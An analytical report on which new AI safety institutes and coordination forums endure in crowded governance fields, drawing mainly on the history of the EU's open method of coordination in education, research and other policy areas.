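# Which new AI safety institutions and coordination forums last in fields that are already regulated

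## What counts as a durable AI safety body, and what makes a field crowded?

Since 2023 governments and companies have set up many organisations and arrangements to deal with the risks of advanced AI. The best known are the AI safety institutes, government-backed technical bodies that test the most capable AI models and advise on their dangers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT and around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Other governments followed with their own institutes. Further summits, an international network of the institutes, and several sets of promises by companies also followed.

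As at the Bletchley summit, "AI safety" here mostly means the study and reduction of risks from AI systems at or beyond the current state of the art, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Global Partners Digital, a digital policy and human rights group, pointed out in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) that some organisations use the phrase more widely, to include harms already under way, such as discrimination and surveillance.

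When the newcomers arrived, international standards committees had already been working on AI for six years, the OECD (a group of mostly rich market democracies) had adopted AI principles in 2019, and diplomats at the UN had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Which newcomers last in such a field depends partly on how we define lasting.

### Bodies, forums and promises

An institute has paid staff and a budget that somebody has to renew. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government institutions with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They were small. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most institutes had about $10 million a year and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff,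 while the British institute had by far the largest budget, at roughly £50 million a year. Even these basic figures are uncertain, since Araujo and colleagues list the British funding as £100 million until 2030, which is hard to reconcile with £50 million a year.

A coordination forum is a recurring meeting or network, such as the institutes' network, that aligns its members' conduct but has no power to bind them. According to CSIS, the network's founding text, the Seoul Statement of May 2024, contains no rules on leadership or voting, so members worked by consensus or opted in to whatever suited them. A forum of this kind is staffed by its members' employees, so it can end without anyone losing a job if nobody calls the next meeting.

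Voluntary commitments have no staff or meetings. At Bletchley, for example, companies agreed to let outsiders test their latest models (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). Such a promise can stay on a website indefinitely, so asking whether it survives means little without also asking whether the signatories still act on it and who checks.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft about a body that China proposed in 2025, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) score fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments. Each gets one point for each of five features: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scores five and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a grouping that fifteen countries launched in 2020) scores four. The institutes' network gets three, the Bletchley and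 Seoul summits two each, and China's proposed organisation one. The scale helps distinguish a body from a meeting, but it mixes laws with organisations and measures formal structure rather than activity. Despite its four points, GPAI had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance measures when Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Global AI governance*.

### Durability, uptake and safety

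Durability here means continued activity, with staff, money and a recognisable function, after the founding sponsors or political moment have gone. An institute still spending its first grant under the minister who created it has not yet been tested, however busy it is. The test comes when the government changes, the first funding period ends or a summit host prefers another topic.

Uptake, which is separate from durability, means that others use a body's procedures or outputs, as when a regulator adopts its tests, a standards committee copies its definitions or a company runs its software. A text can last without uptake. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, and it remained formally in place. Yet Roberts and colleagues note that by 2023 fewer than a quarter of them had worked with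 UNESCO on the accompanying policy tools. Uptake can also continue after a body closes. The British institute released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software, so programmers could keep using it if the institute shut down.

Neither durability nor uptake shows that AI has become safer. Araujo and colleagues describe how some critics of the institutes argue that developers can game the standard tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about what happens once people use it in hospitals or banks. If these critics are right, AI might become only slightly safer even if every regulator adopted the institutes' evaluations.

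There is also some evidence that setting up AI safety institutions is easier than doing the safety work they exist to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group of mostly Beijing-based researchers, rates 24 countries on their readiness for the risks of advanced AI, using data up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings are based on public documents, so they may miss work that governments don't publicise.

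### Five things that can happen to a new body

The simplest outcome is that a body continues, keeping its name, its mandate and its own budget line. The sign of this is dated work that its own staff produced in the past year.

A body may also continue under a new name or mandate, keeping its people and money. In an early example, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Anyone who tracked only names would record two closures and two new bodies within the year, although the same effort had continued throughout. Cases where the mandate changes as well are harder to classify. If a renamed institute stops testing advanced models for danger, the organisation has survived but its safety function has not, and a fair record should include both facts.

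A body is absorbed when an established organisation takes over its work and it stops existing separately. It no longer has its own director, budget line or publications, and the larger organisation continues the work under its own name. Absorption is different from having a host, which is an established organisation that houses, staffs or pays for a newer one. The American institute sat from the start inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. Japan placed its institute in an agency that promotes information technology, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. A hosted institute has not been absorbed as long as it has its own head and puts its own name on its work.

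A body is dormant when it still formally exists but does nothing meaningful. The best sign is that it misses its own schedule, as when a yearly forum skips a year and sets no new date. For an institute, a year without publications, tests or hiring is a reasonable threshold, though any cutoff is a convention. Very young bodies are hard to classify. In autumn 2024, Araujo and colleagues found no public news of action by the recently launched Chinese AI Safety Network. They also could not tell whether the projects on its English-language website were the network's own or work its participants would have done anyway. The network may have been dormant, slow to start, or working out of public view.

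A body counts as dissolved only if a government closed it or its funding lapsed on a known date, and nobody took over its work. Dissolution is the easiest outcome to verify when it happens openly. But governments have little reason to announce a closure when saying nothing is easier, so some bodies that look dormant have probably effectively dissolved.

### How to count a crowd

A crowded field is a policy area in which several established bodies already have mandates, procedures and expertise covering the same questions. Political scientists use the related term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one broad issue, with none in charge of the others. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes measuring the AI regime complex by its scale, diversity and density. Åse Gornitzka, who studies EU policymaking, uses "institutional saturation"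 to describe how far procedures and decision routines already fill a policy area.

The headline counts of AI governance initiatives and institutions are large. In October 2023, just before the first AI safety institutes, Global Partners Digital counted more than 50 active international AI governance initiatives, with nearly as many forums or bodies behind them. Close to a quarter came from the UN system, and only two, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, aimed at binding rules. Guey and colleagues start from a later inventory of more than a hundred institutions. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes a scheme that sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are. The scheme had eight layers in 2020 and fifteen in 2025.

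Totals like these are a poor measure of crowding, because bodies with different jobs would not get in each other's way. Roberts and colleagues argue that AI is a bundle of loosely connected problems, and that nobody should expect much coordination between UN talks on autonomous weapons and a committee that writes risk-management procedures for businesses. Crowding has to be measured by counting mandates over the same question. At least four bodies claim a role in setting technical standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Companies can choose among them for the rules they like. Even with this overlap, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) found that no standards body had produced a standard for how one AI system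 should work with another.

Standing committees also count towards crowding, because a newcomer must fit around their members, chairs and work programmes. ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. By December 2020 the committee had published six standards and was preparing 22 more, with 31 national members participating and 16 observing, according to an ISO page from the time.

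Reporting duties add to crowding because each one gives the same company or ministry another form to fill in. By this measure, the field has been getting more crowded since 2023. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to report on how they handle systemic risks, but the low scores for incident reporting in the 24-country comparison suggest that many governments still ask for little.

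Demand on the same few experts is the hardest part of crowding to measure and may matter most. CSIS observed in 2024 that the G7, the UN, the OECD, GPAI, ISO and others all took time from a small, though growing, community of government staff with credible knowledge of AI governance and safety. This is the impression of people who talk to officials, not a count, but rough arithmetic supports it. If each of the fifty-odd initiatives of 2023 held only two meetings a year, a government that wanted to follow them all would have to send someone competent to about a hundred meetings, which an institute of 25 people, most of them hired to test models, could not do.

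### What was already there

The established organisations could already do a good deal on AI when the institutes arrived. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, lists trustworthiness, governance and the testing of AI systems in its programme. Standards committees have a special role in Europe because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A technical standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission requests it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The table shows the position around the end of 2023.

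| Machinery | What it could already do on AI | What it could not do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | Write international standards on AI terms, trustworthiness and management | Make anyone follow them, unless a law or a customer requires it | Roberts and colleagues; ISO/IEC JTC 1 |
| European standards committees | Turn broad legal requirements into technical detail | Rely on a finished AI Act, or draw much expert input from civil society | Roberts and colleagues |
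| NIST | Develop measurement methods and voluntary guidance | Oblige a developer to hand over a model | Araujo and colleagues |
| Sector regulators | Apply existing powers to AI within their own industry | Follow fast-moving general-purpose models across all industries | Araujo and colleagues |
| OECD | Issue principles, collect policy data, serve as GPAI's secretariat | Bind states, or win easy acceptance outside its mostly European membership | Roberts and colleagues; Global Partners Digital |
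| G7 | Agree a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Define its key terms or explain how to carry it out | CSIS |
| UN and its agencies | Bring nearly every state to one text | Make states act on it | Roberts and colleagues |

None of these organisations seems to have had a team ready to test a leading company's unreleased models for dangerous abilities. Until 2023, the companies and a few nonprofit groups did that work. So the institutes entered a field that was crowded with bodies working on standards and principles but nearly empty in model testing, which the institutes did best. The older group of organisations and forums has kept growing since then. *AI Regulation Globally*, a guide by the law firm RPC, lists a new UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027.

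### Smothered or housed

One expectation is that established bodies will crowd out a new one, because they have the legal mandates, are routinely consulted, and compete for the same officials. Araujo and colleagues warn that institutes may duplicate work that standards organisations already have the expertise and legitimacy to do, and may blur who is responsible for what. Global Partners Digital expected some consolidation as time and money ran short. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing organisations than add new ones, because each addition risks dividing authority further.

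The opposite expectation is that existing institutions will support a new body. An established agency can supply a payroll and a legal basis, and it may badly need what the new body produces. The G7's code calls on developers to identify and reduce risks but gives little guidance on how, and CSIS saw the institutes' testing tools as a way to provide it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two routes to standards for advanced AI, one through the existing standards bodies and one through the institutes themselves. The two can be combined, since each country's ISO member may delegate work to another organisation. However, *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new organisations, suggests that purpose-built ones may cope better with the novelty of advanced AI, but notes that states now tend to extend existing institutions.

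If existing bodies crowd out new ones, newcomers should go dormant or close sooner where many bodies hold mandates over the same question than where few do. If existing bodies instead sustain new ones, the survivors should be those with an established organisation that pays the salaries or uses the results, and many of them should have changed their name or mandate. Absorption fits both explanations, because the new body disappears but its work moves to another organisation. Telling which explanation applies requires checking whether, a few years after the move, the host still runs the tests and anybody acts on the results.

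## Why did one EU coordination method develop differently in education and in research?

In March 2000, EU leaders meeting in Lisbon announced a way to align national policies without passing new laws, and asked for it to be used in both education and research. The EU already had a large apparatus for research policy and a much smaller one for education, so the two sectors come close to a natural experiment on whether established institutions crowd out a new coordination method or support it. Gornitzka studied both sectors in the early years and education again in 2018.

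### Coordination without law

The leaders called it the open method of coordination (OMC), although governments had already used much of it to prepare for the single currency and to coordinate employment policy. *Coordinating policies for a "Europe of knowledge"* (Gornitzka, 2005) lists four steps from the summit's conclusions. Governments first agree on guidelines for the whole Union, with timetables for meeting short-, medium- and long-term goals. They then choose indicators and benchmarks, numerical where possible, to compare each country with the best in the world. Next, each government turns the guidelines into its own targets and measures, allowing for national and regional differences. Finally, governments and EU bodies regularly monitor and review progress, with the stated aim of learning from one another.

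In research policy, for example, EU leaders set a goal in 2002 of raising spending on research and development from 1.9% of the EU's GDP to 3% by 2010, with two-thirds of the money to come from the private sector. Statisticians already collected the figures needed to track this. Member states then set national targets, and their officials met to compare measures such as tax breaks for companies that do research.

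According to *Hard and Soft Law in the Construction of Social Europe*, ordinary EU legislation creates uniform rules, penalties for states that fail to adopt them and a route to court, whereas the OMC has no formal penalties and its open-ended guidelines are not legally binding.

Gornitzka found several reasons in the academic literature why a government would take the trouble. Officials might learn what had worked elsewhere and copy it. Reporting deadlines would make ministries put the same subjects on their agendas at about the same time, whether or not they had learned anything. Published scores would make ministers want to look good, or at least avoid embarrassment. The meetings would bring together people who did not normally deal with one another, which could change who had a say in policy at home.

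Benchmarking was difficult to apply partly because it came from private companies, where head office can make managers act on the lessons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had no such power over national education ministers. In practice the OMC looked much like the OECD's existing work with statistics and peer reviews. For Gornitzka, the main differences were that ministers had agreed on shared political goals, that the cycle repeated, and that the process was part of the EU's wider political system.

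The method's vagueness helped the leaders agree on it. Leaders who wanted to limit the EU's power liked that it seemed to leave governments in charge, while those who wanted deeper integration saw a way into subjects where the EU had little legal authority. Schäfer (2006) argues that non-binding coordination is mainly a way for governments to compromise when they lack substantial agreement. In his three cases, the IMF, the OECD and the EU, governments adopted it during institutional crises, and it kept negotiations from breaking down. If he is right, such a process is unlikely to change policy much, because its founders had not agreed on what to change.

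The leaders also left much of the detail open. No official text set out exact procedures beyond the four steps, so officials in each policy area had to work out for themselves what "doing the OMC" meant.

### How full was each field?

Gornitzka (2007), in *The Lisbon Process*, started from the idea in organisation theory that the more elaborate and dominant an existing structure is, the more likely it is to absorb a new task and the less likely anyone is to build a new structure for it. So she expected that how quickly and deeply the open method of coordination (OMC) took hold would depend on how saturated with institutions each field already was. She also thought the kind of procedure mattered, since a new method may fit easily into some routines and clash with others.

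She looked for three signs that the OMC had become established: participants shared rules and roles, somebody had assigned staff and money to the process, and people had come to treat it as a normal part of their work without constantly asking whether it was worthwhile. She used official documents, working-group reports, minutes of meetings and 15 interviews from 2005 and 2006 with people involved at the European level, some of whom also gave her private notes and emails. This is good evidence of what happened in Brussels, but it can't show much about what changed in schools or laboratories, and people who have spent years on a process may overrate it.

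The two fields started from very different positions. In research, the EU had been running large multi-year funding schemes, the Framework Programmes, since 1984. It had its own research centres, a large department and committees with settled procedures for designing and running the programmes. Ministers focused mostly on the size of the budget and what it would fund. The EU treaty also allowed them to coordinate national research policies, but in practice the funding overshadowed this.

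Education entered the EU treaties only in 1992, under an article that ruled out harmonising national laws. The EU's education programmes were popular but far smaller than its research programmes, and national authorities played a larger part in running them. *Soft Structure vs. Soft Measure* places education in the weakest category of EU powers and describes it as the EU policy that the open method of coordination (OMC) has influenced most.

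### Education: a new structure with its own defenders

Officials in the Commission's Directorate-General for Education and Culture took up the open method of coordination (OMC) at once. One person told Gornitzka that people in the education field immediately understood the OMC as "a method for us". The department assigned permanent staff to the work and found a budget line for it in SOCRATES, an existing education programme.

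The education ministers agreed on goals in stages. In 2001 they settled on three very broad aims: better quality, easier access, and more openness to the wider world. They divided these into 13 objectives in 2002, and in May 2003 they chose five benchmarks for 2010, which covered school dropouts, graduates in maths and science, educational attainment, reading skills and adult learning. They could not agree on a benchmark for education spending. They also insisted that the five benchmarks were reference levels for the European average, not targets for individual countries, although Gornitzka noted that Austria and the Netherlands adopted them as national targets.

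The Commission set up eight working groups from the second half of 2001, and close to 500 experts took part in the first years. Most came from national education ministries, but about 30 European associations, including those of teachers, employers, parents and universities, also sent people. Many of the experts had little idea at first what they were supposed to do. Some described the OMC as "landing in their lap", and others compared the meetings to an extreme sport. Commission officials largely decided what the groups worked on, and their informal judgement of a group mostly determined whether it continued.

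The work on statistics became the most firmly established. In 2002 a Standing Group on Indicators and Benchmarks began advising the Commission, and most member states sent people regularly. One unit in the education department kept pushing for numbers. By 2005 the Commission had opened a research centre in Italy, outside the education department, to develop indicators of lifelong learning, and the following year the EU strengthened the legal basis for its education statistics. The process was supposed to work without law, but part of it now had a legal basis. That law and the research centre would have made the process harder to shut down.

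Education officials had another reason to want their own process. The European Employment Strategy, an older process for coordinating labour policy, had begun to treat education and lifelong learning as part of getting people into work. The treaty's employment article allowed the EU to issue recommendations to member states on these subjects, but the education article did not. The OMC gave education ministers and the Commission's education department a way to reclaim the subject. They were also unhappy with their existing way of working, because each change in the Council's rotating presidency disrupted the agenda.

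The OMC also had a rival outside the EU, the Bologna process, in which European governments were already reforming university degrees together, so at first the OMC did not cover higher education. From 2004 the Commission grouped its work on Bologna and on a similar process for vocational training under one heading, "Education and Training 2010". By then the OMC had become what Gornitzka calls a magnet for other initiatives, including some that the Commission had been preparing before Lisbon.

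Other parts of the method developed slowly. In November 2003 the Commission published a pessimistic review of progress and asked governments to report every year from 2004. By early 2005 only Sweden and Norway, which takes part from outside the EU, had reported. Later that year every education ministry submitted a report in the Commission's standard format. Peer review was even weaker. The Commission reorganised the thematic groups and introduced site visits in 2005, but five years after Lisbon there was still no settled way for countries to learn from one another. Gornitzka concluded that the process had become partly institutionalised.

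### Research: an existing committee takes it on

The Commission's research department began with a benchmarking exercise from September 2000 to January 2003. A group nominated by the national ministers worked from 20 indicators, 15 of which already existed. Five expert groups, made up mostly of academics, then described good practice in areas such as investment and scientific productivity. National ministries had played little part in comparing policies, so they had little stake in the conclusions.

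By then officials were using the OMC name for several different activities. Papers from the time mention "o.m.c. light" and activities containing "elements of" the method. Gornitzka concluded that in research the OMC labelled existing procedures more than it created new ones. Reform was mainly presented as part of the European Research Area, a plan for a more unified European research system that the Commission had proposed two months before the Lisbon summit.

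The 3% spending goal gave the OMC a more definite place in research policy. In 2003 ministers handed the process to the Scientific and Technical Research Committee (CREST), which brought together senior officials from national research ministries under a chair from the Commission. CREST's mandate had included coordinating national research policies since its creation in 1974, but it had achieved little of this. From January 2004 the OMC was on the agenda of every CREST meeting.

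CREST appointed five expert groups, and committee members from national ministries volunteered to lead them. So the process depended on national civil servants who could work on it part-time at best. The Commission described itself as a facilitator. It also started separate projects called "OMC" inside the Framework Programme, which surprised some CREST members.

Ministries and agencies had to supply information to the groups on top of their normal work, and they soon began to resist. According to Gornitzka, they were tired of reporting but had nothing against European coordination. For the second cycle, CREST promised a "clearer and lighter model" in which countries could choose what to join. It also hesitated to tell individual countries what to do. Still, its members agreed that the process was worth continuing, and it became a normal part of CREST's work.

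Research officials needed the OMC less than education officials did, because no other department was trying to take over their subject and everyone already accepted that research was central to economic competitiveness. If the leaders had not endorsed the method so publicly, CREST might have done even less with it. Gornitzka found no sign that EU institutions forced the committee to act, but she thought it may have felt some social pressure.

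### How much does saturation explain?

As Gornitzka expected, a new structure grew in education, which had few existing procedures (low saturation), while an old committee took on the work in research, which had many. But the two cases also differed in several other ways. Education had an enthusiastic department, ministers who disliked their existing procedures, and a rival process, the employment strategy, moving into their policy area. Some of this goes along with low saturation, since a department without legal powers has more use for a non-binding method. The employment strategy's advance does not follow from it, however, and without that advance education ministers might have cared much less. Gornitzka treats this clash between sectors as a separate cause of change.

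She also described saturation without quantifying it. The contrast between research and education in 2000 is large enough that few people would dispute it. If two fields were closer in saturation, a researcher might call one saturated because the new method had failed there, which would make the explanation circular.

Indicators and shared numerical goals took hold in both education and research, but officials in both sectors struggled to organise peer review or agree on what counted as good practice. Saturation seems to have affected where the process was based and who ran it more than which parts worked.

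### What the research process achieved

The European Commission's *The Open Method of Coordination in Research Policy* (2009) assesses the CREST process after about five years. Independent experts carried out the assessment at the request of the Commission's research department, drawing on 174 interviews with civil servants in the 27 member states and Norway. Only some of the interviewees had sat on a CREST working group. The experts defined five degrees of coordination and five of learning to avoid arguing over vague words.

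| Degree | Coordination between countries | Learning from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | Countries do not adjust to one another | Policy changes without any foreign source |
| Weak | Non-concerted: countries adjust to one another without a plan | Inspiration: a policy abroad prompts a change in one instrument |
| Moderate | Positive: countries cooperate on specific, limited goals | Combined inspiration: officials draw on good examples from several countries |
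| Strong | Policy integration: countries actively coordinate their final goals | Emulation: a country takes over the ideas and methods behind a whole policy |
| Strongest | Strategic: countries develop a common vision and act on it | Reflexive learning: emulation with substantial original adaptation at the political level |

For learning, the experts placed the process at "combined inspiration" and gave three main examples. One country used a CREST report on the internationalisation of research to plan cooperation with a country outside the EU. In another, three interviewees said a report on universities had influenced how the government promoted and measured university research. A third, smaller country used the work on tax measures when it redesigned its own. These examples are credible but modest. The officials were describing their own learning and had other sources, so it is hard to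 know what would have happened without CREST.

The experts rated coordination "non-concerted", the lowest degree above none. Almost no interviewee said that their country had followed the recommendations as written. The process had no procedure for turning recommendations into common guidelines, or for checking afterwards what governments had done. Even this rating may be too high, because the experts based it partly on the same examples of learning. A country that changes its tax rules after reading about several others has learned something, but has not necessarily moved closer to any other country's policy.

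Few people at national level knew about the process. The European Commission's experts found that most interviewees who had not sat on a working group had hardly heard of it, and that those who had taken part knew little about groups other than their own. Many confused it with other EU research schemes. When shown a list of the reports, 48 of the 174 people recognised the best-known one, on internationalisation. Only ten recognised the review of Romania's policies, and ten the review of Lithuania's. The experts warned that these figures were not statistically representative. But since the sample included people who had worked on the reports, awareness among research officials in general was probably lower.

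Practical obstacles limited awareness of the groups' results at home. Participants rarely had time to spread the results once their group had finished. Many ministries kept the staff who dealt with the EU apart from those who made national policy, and some countries sent junior officials or outside experts with little influence at home. Awareness was somewhat higher when a group's topic matched a national priority. A few ministries also sent staff to the groups for training, a use nobody had planned.

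The interviews suggest that learning and coordination can interfere with each other. Participants said that open discussions became cautious once the group started writing its report. People watched their wording and defended national interests, and the discussions became more like negotiations. Interviewees also disagreed about what should come next. Some wanted follow-up checks and eventually penalties, while others wanted longer cycles and no strict recommendations. The experts' proposal to learn first and coordinate afterwards is sensible enough, but it doesn't explain how to keep people frank when they know that commitments will follow.

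### Distinct and exposed, or sheltered and faint

In her 2005 paper, Gornitzka had already considered what might happen to the two processes if the Lisbon strategy failed. The education process was easy to identify, with its own groups and programme, but it drew its formal authority from the Lisbon summit. Even the draft EU constitution of the time did not explicitly recognise it. If the strategy fell into disrepute, education could suffer what she called "guilt by association".

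The process looked safer in research. CREST was a permanent committee whose mandate did not depend on Lisbon or on the OMC, and the funding programmes would continue in any case. The drawback was that the OMC was only one tool among many and not the centre of research policy. The process was still not fully secure, because its fate depended on how the European Research Area fared.

In 2004 a high-level group under Wim Kok reviewed the Lisbon strategy at its halfway point and concluded that the OMC had fallen short of expectations. The group wanted governments to be praised and criticised more openly for their performance on a few key indicators. There was almost none of this in education and research. Neither sector had official league tables, and there were so many indicators that most countries did well on something.

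By 2007 Gornitzka had noticed that education had full-time staff in the Commission whose job was to keep the OMC going. This made the OMC less fragile there than it had looked, because a process with defenders inside the system is more likely to survive attacks from outside. In research, no one worked on the OMC full-time. CREST would almost certainly have survived the end of the Lisbon strategy, but it could have dropped the OMC from its agenda without anybody losing a job.

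So a host committee protects a new process if its political sponsors fail, but not if the committee itself loses interest. A separate structure depends more on its sponsors at first. If it lasts long enough to acquire staff, a budget and regular users, the staff and users have reason to defend it when the sponsors leave.

### Why education's process survived

When the Lisbon strategy ended in 2010, the EU was well short of its 3% research spending goal and the OMC had fallen out of favour, but the education process continued. Corbett (2013), in *Governing Education, Governing Europe?*, followed that process through the original strategy, its 2005 relaunch and its successor, Europe 2020, and found that its governance structure had stabilised. She argued that the method had strengths in policy areas where governments are sensitive about national control.

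Gornitzka (2018), in *Organising Soft Governance in Hard Times*, calls it an unlikely survivor and considers four explanations.

- **Delivery.** An organisation may survive because it produces the results it was created to produce. Gornitzka rejects this for education, because the process had only limited effects on what member states actually did.
- **Political battle.** It may survive because its supporters are strong enough to protect it. There is something to this, since the education sector used the process as a platform to defend itself and to advertise its contribution to European integration.
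- **Institutionalisation.** People may come to see it as a normal and proper way of working. Gornitzka puts most weight on this. The practices gradually became routine and gained legitimacy, and officials kept them up.
- **Fashion.** It may survive because it follows a form of organisation that is popular at the time. This could help explain why the OMC spread so quickly after 2000, but education kept its arrangements after the label had lost its appeal.

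Gornitzka had recorded the budget line, permanent staff, national reports and regular meetings by 2007, three years before the strategy that had justified them ended, so these signs of routine were visible before the process was tested. This partly answers the objection that the third explanation merely restates the outcome, since anything that lasts for 18 years will look routine. But because only one process survived, it is hard to say how much difference routine would have made without a sector that also wanted to defend itself.

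Although the process failed to change national policy, it let EU officials and ministers take up subjects that had largely been off limits, and it made this kind of cooperation seem normal. Schäfer's argument may even help to explain why the process survived, since governments have little reason to end a process that places few demands on them.

*The Career of the Open Method of Coordination* (2010) describes a related tension in the employment strategy and the Lisbon agenda. A non-binding process needs a constant supply of new items to hold political attention, but it must also stay stable enough for anyone to carry policies out. The education process seems to have done both by changing its topics and working groups while keeping its basic routine.

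### What became of the two structures

"Education and Training 2020" replaced "Education and Training 2010" and kept its working groups. The Commission was still paying for evaluations near the end of that period. In 2019 it published an *Assessment of tools and deliverables under the framework for European cooperation in education and training* by the consultancies ICF and Technopolis. In February 2021 the education ministers adopted a further framework, which runs to 2030. It also provides for working groups and keeps the Standing Group on Indicators and Benchmarks, which was 24 years old by 2026. The programme has changed its name twice and the term OMC is now less common, but the structure is recognisably the one that Commission officials began to build in 2001.

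What became of CREST is harder to trace. In 2010 ministers renamed it the European Research Area Committee, or ERAC, and later added innovation to its title. In 2015 the Commission began offering governments peer reviews and "mutual learning exercises" on research policy. These closely resemble what CREST's groups had done, but the Framework Programme now pays for them and outside experts do much of the work. When ministers reorganised the European Research Area in 2021, they kept ERAC as a strategic adviser, while a new Commission expert group, the ERA Forum, took on much of the practical coordination. The ministers also reaffirmed the 3% goal, 11 years after its original deadline.

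In the categories used earlier for AI bodies, education's process continued under new names and kept its main function, while research is closer to absorption. The committee that housed the research OMC still exists under another name, and governments still compare their research policies, but the OMC no longer has a separate place there. There is much better evidence that these successors exist than that national ministries use what they produce, because Gornitzka's last study dates from 2018 and the CREST assessment from 2009.

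## Does the pattern hold in other EU policy areas, and does it carry over to AI?

The OMC got its own structure in education, which had few existing EU procedures, but in research, which had many, it was attached to an established committee and remained weak. EU governments used or considered the method in several other areas. Some fit the same pattern, but immigration does not, and employment and social policy changed a good deal once other procedures developed around them.

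### Employment and social inclusion

The open method of coordination (OMC) started in employment policy. Under the Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997, ministers adopt employment guidelines every year, governments report on what they have done, and ministers can send a recommendation to a country that has not responded. Ministers issue the guidelines as a decision, which is binding in EU law. Bruno de Witte, in a collection on the OMC introduced by Psychogiopoulou (2018), calls this legal cover deceptive because the decision only obliges governments to take the guidelines into account.

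After the Lisbon summit, governments launched a separate OMC for social inclusion, the EU's term for work against poverty and exclusion, with weaker legal backing. The treaty allowed the EU to encourage cooperation in this area, but only through a procedure in which the European Parliament decides jointly with ministers. De Witte points out that governments launched the process without using that procedure. They also set up a Social Protection Committee, which has two members from each country and two from the Commission.

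Both processes developed their own committees and reporting cycles, as the saturation account predicts where the EU has few ways of comparing national policies. They then lost much of their independence after the financial crisis, when the EU created the European Semester, a yearly review of national budgets and economic policies. Stéphane de la Rosa argues in the same collection that the Semester diluted the older processes for employment, social inclusion and health. The Semester has many of the same steps, such as national programmes and country reports, but its purpose is to keep national policies within budget rules. A government that ignores its recommendations can face a procedure that leads to financial penalties.

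Health care is an example of the change. The Commission extended the OMC to health care in 2004. Governments wrote separate health reports only for 2005, then covered health care in their social inclusion plans until 2010. After that, they covered its cost in the reform plans they write for the Semester. The Social Protection Committee kept the softer work on access and quality, with indicators such as cancer survival and vaccination rates. In June 2017, it and the Employment Committee asked the EU to build on the OMC for social protection and inclusion in its new plans for social rights, and to explain how it would avoid duplicate procedures.

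A field's saturation can change. In 2000 the EU had no yearly budget review that covered anti-poverty policy or hospital reform, but a decade later it did. Gornitzka finished her comparison of education and research in 2007, too early to see how a powerful new process could affect an older one that had started in a field with few existing institutions.

### Workplace safety

The EU already had extensive law on workplace health and safety, including a 1989 framework directive and many detailed directives that followed it. *Towards a New Community Strategy on Health and Safety at Work?* (2003) describes how policy shifted from regulation to persuasion during the 1990s. The Commission was still trying out various unproven soft procedures, and the strategy it proposed in March 2002 did not turn them into a coherent system. The parallel with the OMC is loose because these were assorted procedures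 alongside binding law, whereas the OMC was planned as a single cycle.

Still, the case reveals a gap in the idea of saturation, because a field can have many rules without having a body able to take on new work. The Commission's workplace safety division was small, had no power to make countries inspect workplaces, and had lost a good part of its resources to a separate EU agency over which it had little control. Workplace safety and research would both count as crowded fields by their number of laws and procedures, but research also had a permanent committee of senior officials that could take on a new task.

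The agency, founded in Bilbao in 1994, is still running. Its own legal basis and budget help to explain how it could do well in a field full of older rules while the office already there struggled.

### Immigration and asylum

Immigration is the hardest case for the saturation account. The EU gained the power to make immigration and asylum law only when the Amsterdam Treaty took effect in 1999, so it had little law and few settled procedures in this area. The European Commission proposed an OMC for immigration in July 2001 and one for asylum later that year. Agence Europe's *Commission approves series of documents demonstrating the EU's ability to make progress*, a news report from the time, describes the Commission's first suggestions for European guidelines, on which it wanted to consult before making a formal proposal.

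Immigration looked like a suitable area. Kaiser and Prange (2002), in *A new concept of deepening European integration?*, list three situations for which the Commission thought the method suitable:

- subjects close to national identity, such as education
- subjects where national systems differ too much to harmonise, such as employment
- subjects where governments did not want common laws yet but were willing to move towards a shared goal, such as asylum and immigration

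They also counted immigration among the areas where governments already seemed to be applying the method.

Governments were holding back. In *Immigration* (2003), the European Parliament called on the Council, where national ministers meet, to finally take a position on the Commission's proposals. Parliament also insisted that the open method of coordination (OMC) could not replace the laws it was waiting for, and warned against using the method to delay them or hide a deadlock. By 2018, de Witte mentioned immigration only as an area where governments might have used the OMC.

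One likely reason is that interior ministries saw control of immigration as part of national sovereignty, and an OMC would have brought new people and ideas into the process. Governments were also negotiating binding laws, and in 2003 they adopted directives on family reunification and long-term residents, which Gyeney (2018), in *Hard and Soft Law in EU's Integration Policy*, describes as rather watered down. Asylum policy also developed through a series of common laws and, from 2011, a support office that has since become the EU Agency for Asylum.

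One part of the field, the integration of immigrants, did develop what Gyeney calls a "quasi" OMC. Governments did not want common rules on integration. From 2002 they appointed national contact points to exchange information, and in 2004 they agreed on Common Basic Principles. A fund followed in 2007 and a discussion forum in 2009.

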